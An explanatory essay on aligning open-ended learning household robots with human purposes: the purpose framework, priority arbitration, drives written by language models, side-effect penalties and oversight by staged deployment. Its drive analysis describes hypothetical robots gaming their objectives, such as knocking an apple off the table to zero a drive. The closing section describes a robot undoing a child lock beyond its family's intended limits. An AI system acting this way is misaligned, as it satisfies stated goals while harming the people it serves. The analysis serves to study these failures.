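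The autonomy-alignment problem is that a robot needs freedom to learn tasks nobody listed, while people need that freedom to lead to useful skills and acceptable behaviour. The purpose framework is a proposed answer. Its March 2024 version uses "desire" for the robot's internal copy of a human purpose and lists five open problems, one of them about teams of robots. The revision, *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (2024, revised April 2025), mostly replaces "desire" with "robot purpose" and sorts the difficulties into four sub-problems. The definitions below follow the revision.

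### Purposes, needs and missions

A human purpose is what designers or users want from the robot, stated independently of any one setting. "Fruit sorted by kind" is a purpose that makes sense in any kitchen. In one particular kitchen, that purpose becomes the goal of having apples in the blue bowl and pears on the plate. The framework ties goals to a domain, which consists of the robot's surroundings and its body, so a new arm puts the robot in a new domain even if the kitchen stays the same.

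A purpose takes the form of a need or a mission inside the robot. Designers build needs in before the robot ships. Some needs are implicit, such as a reflex that stops the arm short of an obstacle, while others are explicit quantities, such as the battery level. A need can also concern knowledge, for example having enough pictures of fruit to train a classifier, or it can lead the robot to find out what its users want.

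Missions come later, from instructions, demonstrations or other contact with users. The robot may also give itself a mission that serves one it already has. For example, if the laundry is behind a closed door, it becomes worthwhile for the robot to learn to open doors, even though nobody asked it to.

### Alignment as agreement about states of the world

Let s be a state of one particular home. The family describes s in the terms that matter for a purpose, and e_h(s) is that description. P is the set of descriptions that meet the purpose. The robot has its own sensors and its own description, e_c(s). A function A translates the robot's descriptions into the family's, and the mission M contains every robot description whose translation meets the purpose:

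M = {m : A(m) ∈ P}

In this home, the family's goal and the robot's goal are then two sets of states:

G_h = {s : e_h(s) ∈ P}

G_c = {s : e_c(s) ∈ M}

In this home, the family and the robot are aligned on the purpose if G_h = G_c. The full version also includes sensor noise.

Suppose a kitchen has one apple, one pear and two bowls, and the family wants no bowl to hold more than one kind of fruit. The family's description e_h(s) is the largest number of kinds of fruit in any bowl, and P contains only 1. The robot tells fruit apart by colour, so e_c(s) is the largest number of colours in any bowl, and M also contains only 1.

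| Where the fruit is | Meets the family's purpose | Meets the mission if the apple is red and the pear green | Meets the mission if both are green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in bowl 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Apple in bowl 1, pear in bowl 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apple in bowl 2, pear in bowl 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both in bowl 2 | No | No | Yes |

With a red apple, the two goals contain the same two states and the robot is aligned. When the family buys a green apple, the robot's goal grows to four states and the robot is no longer aligned, although nobody has changed the robot or the purpose.

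By definition, the robot's description is in M exactly when its translation is in P. A correct translation in every state of the home, so that A(e_c(s)) = e_h(s), is therefore enough to guarantee alignment. The translation then equals the family's description, so the robot's description is in M exactly when the family's purpose is met.

The robot's descriptions must also distinguish any state that meets the purpose from any state that doesn't. With two green fruits, "both in bowl 1" and "one in each" have the same description, 1. Any mission that includes one of these states must include the other, so discussing the mission further won't help. The robot needs a better way to describe fruit, just as it once needed a way to represent limescale.

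Both the set of states and the signs of their utilities must agree. The revision defines a need as any description with a nonzero utility, which includes things to avoid as well as things to seek. If an engineer typed a plus instead of a minus in the utility of "hand on the hot hob", the set would stay the same, but the robot would have a reason to touch the hob. Missions are safer in this respect because they inherit their utilities, with the right sign, from the human purpose.

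### Four sub-problems

One sub-problem is arbitration, or deciding what the robot should do when its purposes compete. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to visit a person during the day and gives this a priority of 10, while the robot's built-in need to recharge has a priority of 2. The robot visits all day and risks running out of power, and at night it sometimes disturbs the person on its way to the charger. The user then cuts the priority of visits to 5 and makes night visits count as negative. The robot now recharges when it should and no longer disturbs the person at night.

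The framework multiplies each purpose's utility by its priority. Suppose a daytime visit has a utility of 1, the utility of charging rises from 0 when the battery is full to 4 when it is empty, and the robot does whichever scores higher.

| Battery | Visit, priority 10 | Visit, priority 5 | Charge, priority 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 30% | 10 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Empty | 10 | 5 | 8 |

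With a priority of 10, the robot never charges during the day, and with 5, it charges once the battery falls below 37.5%. But if the utility of charging had ranged only from 0 to 1, an empty battery would have scored 2, and cutting the priority from 10 to 5 would have changed nothing. Users can't choose a sensible priority without knowing the scale of every utility, including those the engineers built in, and few families would know these scales.

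Weighting also allows trade-offs that a family might refuse, since enough successful visits could outweigh a scalded child. Baldassarre and colleagues therefore offer a strict hierarchy instead, in which safety needs come before any mission. This suits preferences that a single number can't express, but it makes the robot ignore its missions whenever it could make anything safer, so the engineers must also decide when a room is safe enough.

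The next sub-problem is giving the robot the right purposes. Engineers can build them in, users can state them in words, or the robot can infer them from examples of results that users liked. These methods have the same weaknesses as written rewards, spoken instructions and demonstrations, respectively.

Grounding turns a purpose into goals for a particular home. The robot has to recognise the objects in front of it, work out that the fruit and bowls matter and the kettle doesn't, and propose arrangements that would count as sorted.

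Finally, the robot must learn to reach those goals, and how much it must learn depends on what the user wants. Suppose four arrangements of the fruit would all count as sorted, and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 90%, 20% and 0% of the time. The robot is ready for a user who just wants tidy fruit, because one reliable arrangement is enough, but a user who will name a particular arrangement later needs all four. For that user, the robot's average of 50% is a better measure of how well it has prepared. Baldassarre and colleagues write the first condition with "there exists" and the second with "for all". The second condition calls for open-ended learning, within limits set by the purpose.

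### Pointing curiosity at the right objects

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested the second kind of purpose on a simulated arm. The arm stood on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. A user told it to "learn to manipulate blue objects", or green ones, without saying what the later tasks would be.

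Their program builds on LEXA, an existing method in which the robot explores wherever several predictors disagree and then practises reaching scenes it has stored as pictures. The new version works as follows:

1. A speech program turns the user's words into text.
2. An object detector lists what is on the table and where.
3. A language model picks out the objects that matter for the purpose.
4. The arm starts near one of those objects.
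5. While exploring, the arm earns a reward with three equal parts. One is for disagreement among the predictors, one for bringing the gripper within 15 cm of a relevant object, and one for raising the object by at least 5 cm.

The researchers then tested the arm on 24 goals, each given as a picture. Six goals were arm postures, two were to reach a cube, eight were to push a cube, and eight were to put a cube in a box. For either purpose, nine goals involved the cube of the right colour, nine involved the cube of the other colour, and six involved no cube.

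On goals with the relevant cube, the arm did clearly better than with LEXA or with a reconstruction of ALAN, a later method that also starts the arm near objects. It learned to put the cube in a box, while the other two methods made no progress on that task. It lost some performance on goals with the other cube, and all the methods performed similarly on posture goals.

The arm also improved at pushing and at putting things in boxes, though the extra rewards covered neither. But putting something in a box is mostly a matter of lifting it, and the designers chose to reward lifting. A purpose such as "learn to fold things" would need different rewards. Naming a colour also made the language model's job easy, the object detector had trained in the same simulation, and Cartoni and colleagues ran their program only three times for each condition.

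Whether focus is worth its cost depends on what the family asks for later. Suppose an unfocused robot would succeed at 40% of all requests, while a focused one succeeds at 70% of those that fit the purpose and 20% of the rest. If a share p of requests fits the purpose, the focused robot is better when

0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.4

which means when p is above 40%. A family that says "learn to handle the laundry" and then mostly asks for help in the kitchen would have been better off saying nothing.

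The test measured usefulness but not damage. A robot told to learn about wine glasses would earn its reward for raising a glass 5 cm, whatever happened to the glass afterwards. It would also spend more time near glasses, which makes it more important to get the safety needs right.

### Turning vague requests into drives

Families do not usually state a purpose clearly enough for a robot to use. *From Language to Drives* tests whether conversation can make the purpose clear enough. One language model talks to the user until the user agrees that it has understood. A second splits the agreed purpose into missions and gives each a weight, and a third writes a drive for each mission. A drive is a formula that measures how far a need or mission is from being met, and it should be zero only when the mission is complete. The robot then learns actions that reduce the drives.

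Because drives remain active between requests, the robot has a reason to return to work if a child takes the apples out again.

The researchers wrote 45 vague requests, such as "Place the apples where they belong", with 15 for each of three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They compared the model's final description of each task with an ideal one they had written, scoring similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

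Dialogue brought the scores to a high and stable level for all three purposes. A picture of the intended result helped a great deal without dialogue, but with dialogue it mainly saved time, reducing the average number of rounds between the user and the model from 4.5 to 3. In some cases the dialogue took as many as 11 rounds, which would test most people's patience, though a standing mission needs the conversation only once.

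Similarity of meaning is a loose measure for this purpose. A description that swapped left and right would share nearly all its words and most of its meaning with the correct one, but the robot would put every apple on the wrong side. An expert's manual check of the missions and drives is more informative. Those for sorting cylinders did very well, but 6 of the 15 sets of drives for stacking failed. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity left over from the conversation, since stacking takes a longer description and it is easier to leave something out.

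They also noticed that the program produced different drives on each run when the purpose was unclear, but essentially the same drives when it was clear. The robot could treat differing drives as a sign that it should ask another question. This check would catch ambiguity but miss anything the program leaves out every time.

The last experiment ran the whole system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot settled into reaching the goal in 3 or 4 iterations, close to the fewest possible from where the objects started. So drives written by a language model can steer a robot's learning efficiently. But this was one short task with a definite end, and it was closer to sorting than to the stacking that caused the failures.

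### An apple on the floor

Unlike a neural network that scores camera images, a drive is short enough to read. The published drive for putting the red apple on the right of the table is, in simplified form,

max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position from left to right. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and from x = 0.5 onwards it is zero. The researchers conclude that this ensures placement on the right side of the table. But the formula contains neither the apple's height nor the table's edge, so it is also zero when the apple is on the floor to the right of the table. A robot that is still bad at grasping might well discover that a single sweep of the arm satisfies it.

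The drive for having the red apple in the hand has a similar gap. It adds up the horizontal distances between the hand and the red apple, then adds 1 if the hand is empty. A robot that holds the green apple directly above the red one therefore scores a perfect zero.

The drives can also conflict. The program gave a weight of 0.2 to holding the red apple, 0.4 to having it on the right, 0.6 to holding the green apple and 0.8 to having the green apple on the left. Suppose positions run from 0 to 1, the red apple is at x = 0.8, and the robot's hand is at the green apple at x = 0.2, at the same depth on the table. Both apples are where they belong. If the robot lets go, the two holding drives are 1.6 and 1, for a weighted total of 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92. If it keeps holding the green apple, the total is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A robot that minimised the weighted total would therefore hold the apple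 indefinitely. Whether a real robot does this depends on how its control program combines the drives.

*Goal Alignment* (2023) defines a stated goal as misaligned if some sequence of actions would achieve it without achieving what the person wanted. In the paper's example, a robot asked for tea could meet the request with poor leaves. The apple on the floor also fits this definition. Misalignment depends on what the robot can do and the state it starts from, so the same drive can be misaligned in one home and harmless in another. The drive max(0, 0.5 − x) would be adequate on a table with a high rim, or for an arm too weak to push an apple over the edge.

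An engineer can repair the drive by adding the distance between the apple's height and the table's. The repaired drive would still be zero even if the apple were bruised or had pushed a glass off the table on its way. With inverse reward design, the robot would treat the drive only as evidence of what the family meant. If someone could define breaking, a built-in need to avoid dropping or breaking things would also cover many cases at once.

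### Penalising the loss of later options

Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to discourage damage without listing what can break. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the agent earns an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. Let V_i(s) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps that future task i would take from state s, or zero if the task has become impossible. In a world without chance, the extra reward amounts to

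β × Σ F(i) × min(V_i(s), V_i(s′))

F(i) is the probability of task i, β sets how much the future counts, and s′ is the state the home would be in if the robot had done nothing.

Suppose there are two equally likely future tasks, putting flowers in the vase and fetching a towel, each five steps away, with γ = 0.9. Each task has a value of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the average is also 0.59. If the robot breaks the vase, the first value drops to zero and the average to 0.30. With β = 10, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by about 3 points, so the robot will take any detour that lowers it by less, without anyone having to mention vases in the reward for the current job.

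The comparison with s′ keeps a robot from interfering with people to protect its own options. If somebody is about to eat the last slice of cake, the task "serve the cake" will soon be impossible, and a robot that only protected its options would gain by taking the plate away. With the comparison, the task is worth zero whatever the robot does, because the cake is gone in s′, so the robot has no reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method removes this incentive in deterministic environments. In small grid worlds, it also avoided side effects better than a penalty for irreversible actions.

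The method mostly complements the purpose framework. It could protect a robot's surroundings while the robot practises alone and no user is there to object. But it protects only what a future task might need. The robot can open a handbag, look through it and close it again without losing any future option, so the method would not penalise this. The family would need a separate purpose that tells the robot to avoid closed bags. Designers must also supply F, a distribution over the tasks they were unable to list. If they counted every possible state as a task, crumbs would get as much weight as the vase.

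### Learning what people want along the way

The robot could also start with little idea of what people want and learn it while working. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that many alignment researchers considered inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, the most promising path. It also reported that people had taught a robot to do backflips by watching short clips of its attempts and choosing the best, but that it was unclear whether such methods could teach subtler human values.

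In a home, interruptions would be a useful source of evidence. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a family does or doesn't mind noise during the baby's nap. A family that minds would stop the robot 80% of the time, and one that doesn't would stop it, for some other reason, 10% of the time. After one interruption, the probability that the family minds is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89

and after two it is 0.98. If the robot makes a noise and nobody stops it, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.18. That last step is sound only if somebody was there to hear. A robot that practises in an empty house hears no objections at all, and if it counts the silence as consent, it will become surer by the day that the family minds nothing.

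A deeper difficulty is that people's goals conflict and people often misjudge them, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*. She would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she finds the scrolling hard to resist. A machine that learned her goals from her behaviour might infer that she wanted more bad news. Asking her would work better here, but people can't always say what they want. Their wishes also change, and after five years the robot will have caused some of the changes.

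Gopnik would look to people who raise children for guidance. Each generation of caregivers has had to produce intelligent, autonomous beings who share its values but can also revise or reject them. They do this by passing on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected place to experiment and invent their own goals. She contrasts caregiving with the social contract, in which independent parties trade off their interests. Caregivers instead come to count an infant's interests as their own.

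The idea has a long history in developmental robotics, whose founders wanted people to "raise" robots. The protected place to experiment is easy to copy. For example, a robot could practise with plastic cups before it handled wine glasses. The rest of child-rearing transfers less well. Caregivers build on children's evolved social instincts, whereas a robot has only what its engineers put in. Parents also accept that a child may grow up to reject their goals, but hardly anyone would buy a household robot that might do the same. Gopnik has in mind genuinely intelligent and autonomous machines, which she thinks would need people's help to form their own goals, but the home-help robot's owners mostly want it to help them.

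### Whether control and open-endedness conflict

All these answers assume that people can direct a robot's learning and still benefit from its freedom. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued that direction and freedom are in tension. They were writing about open-ended search in general, including systems that might design new learning algorithms. People value such systems for producing things they didn't expect, which makes the systems hard to control predictably. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* goes further and treats divergence from human norms as a logical consequence of the abilities that make intelligence open-ended, rather than a design flaw.

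Open-endedness conflicts with prediction. If the engineers could predict every goal the robot would ever set itself, none would be new to them, so by Sigaud and colleagues' definition its learning would not be open-ended for them.

But control doesn't require that much prediction. A rule against opening closed bags removes some goals and leaves an unlimited number of others, just as removing the odd numbers leaves infinitely many even ones. Van Lier and colleagues, including Duro and Vieri Santucci, who both helped develop the purpose framework, compare controlling such agents to living with animals. A dog's owner can't say what the dog will do next but has a good idea of what it can't do, given its body, its past and its surroundings, and arranges the house accordingly.

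The comparison with a dog is weakest for the robot's most useful ability, which is learning new skills. A dog that can't open the cupboard under the sink this year probably won't manage it next year. A robot that looks for new ways to reach its goals may learn to undo the child lock, perhaps to fetch a sponge, and then leave the door open with bleach within a toddler's reach. A rule against harmful goals would not have stopped it, because fetching a sponge is harmless. The new skill removed a protection that the family and the engineers had relied on without writing it down. This is the strongest reason to think that the conflict is more than a matter of definition, because people set limits with particular skills in mind and open-ended learning adds new skills.

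Van Lier and colleagues give different reasons for thinking full alignment is impossible. They ask who has the authority to choose the values, which values to include, what happens when values change, and whether engineers can encode them in all their complexity. These questions would arise even for a robot that learned nothing after leaving the factory, so they aren't evidence against open-ended learning in particular.

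Their practical proposal does address it. They suggest that people should stop trying only to maximise alignment and ask when the remaining risk is acceptable. They set three requirements:

- The risk must be limited. Frequent small failures can be tolerable if someone can easily put them right, while a low probability does not excuse a catastrophe.
- Somebody must be able to justify it to those who bear it. A technology that sells well may still put its risks on people who have no alternative.
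- The judgement must stay open to revision. Playground equipment that was once safe now sometimes burns children in hotter summers.

Robots would enter society in stages. Engineers would first establish what a robot can and can't do, and a group of experts would decide where it may work. The robot would then learn in an organisation such as a hospital or a museum, where several people can watch it, before it reached private homes. The organisation's experience would produce an "authorized envelope", the only set of behaviours the robot would be allowed to learn in a home. Monitoring teams could remove a robot that went wrong, much as authorities remove a dangerous dog, and owners of specialised robots might need a licence.

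This order of events is sensible, but a home presents situations that a museum doesn't, such as a toddler under the sink or a handbag that belongs to the family. The envelope will cover situations that came up in the organisation, but the home-help robot is supposed to be useful in others too. Van Lier and colleagues allow for updates, so the outcome depends on who notices that one is needed.

The company could let its robots practise anything in simulation but require a person's approval before they used a new skill in a home. A robot that mastered 40 new skills in its first month would need more than one approval a day on average. A person asked to approve "undo a stiff catch" would have to realise that the robot could use the skill to open a cupboard latched to keep a child away from bleach, even though none of this would be in the request.
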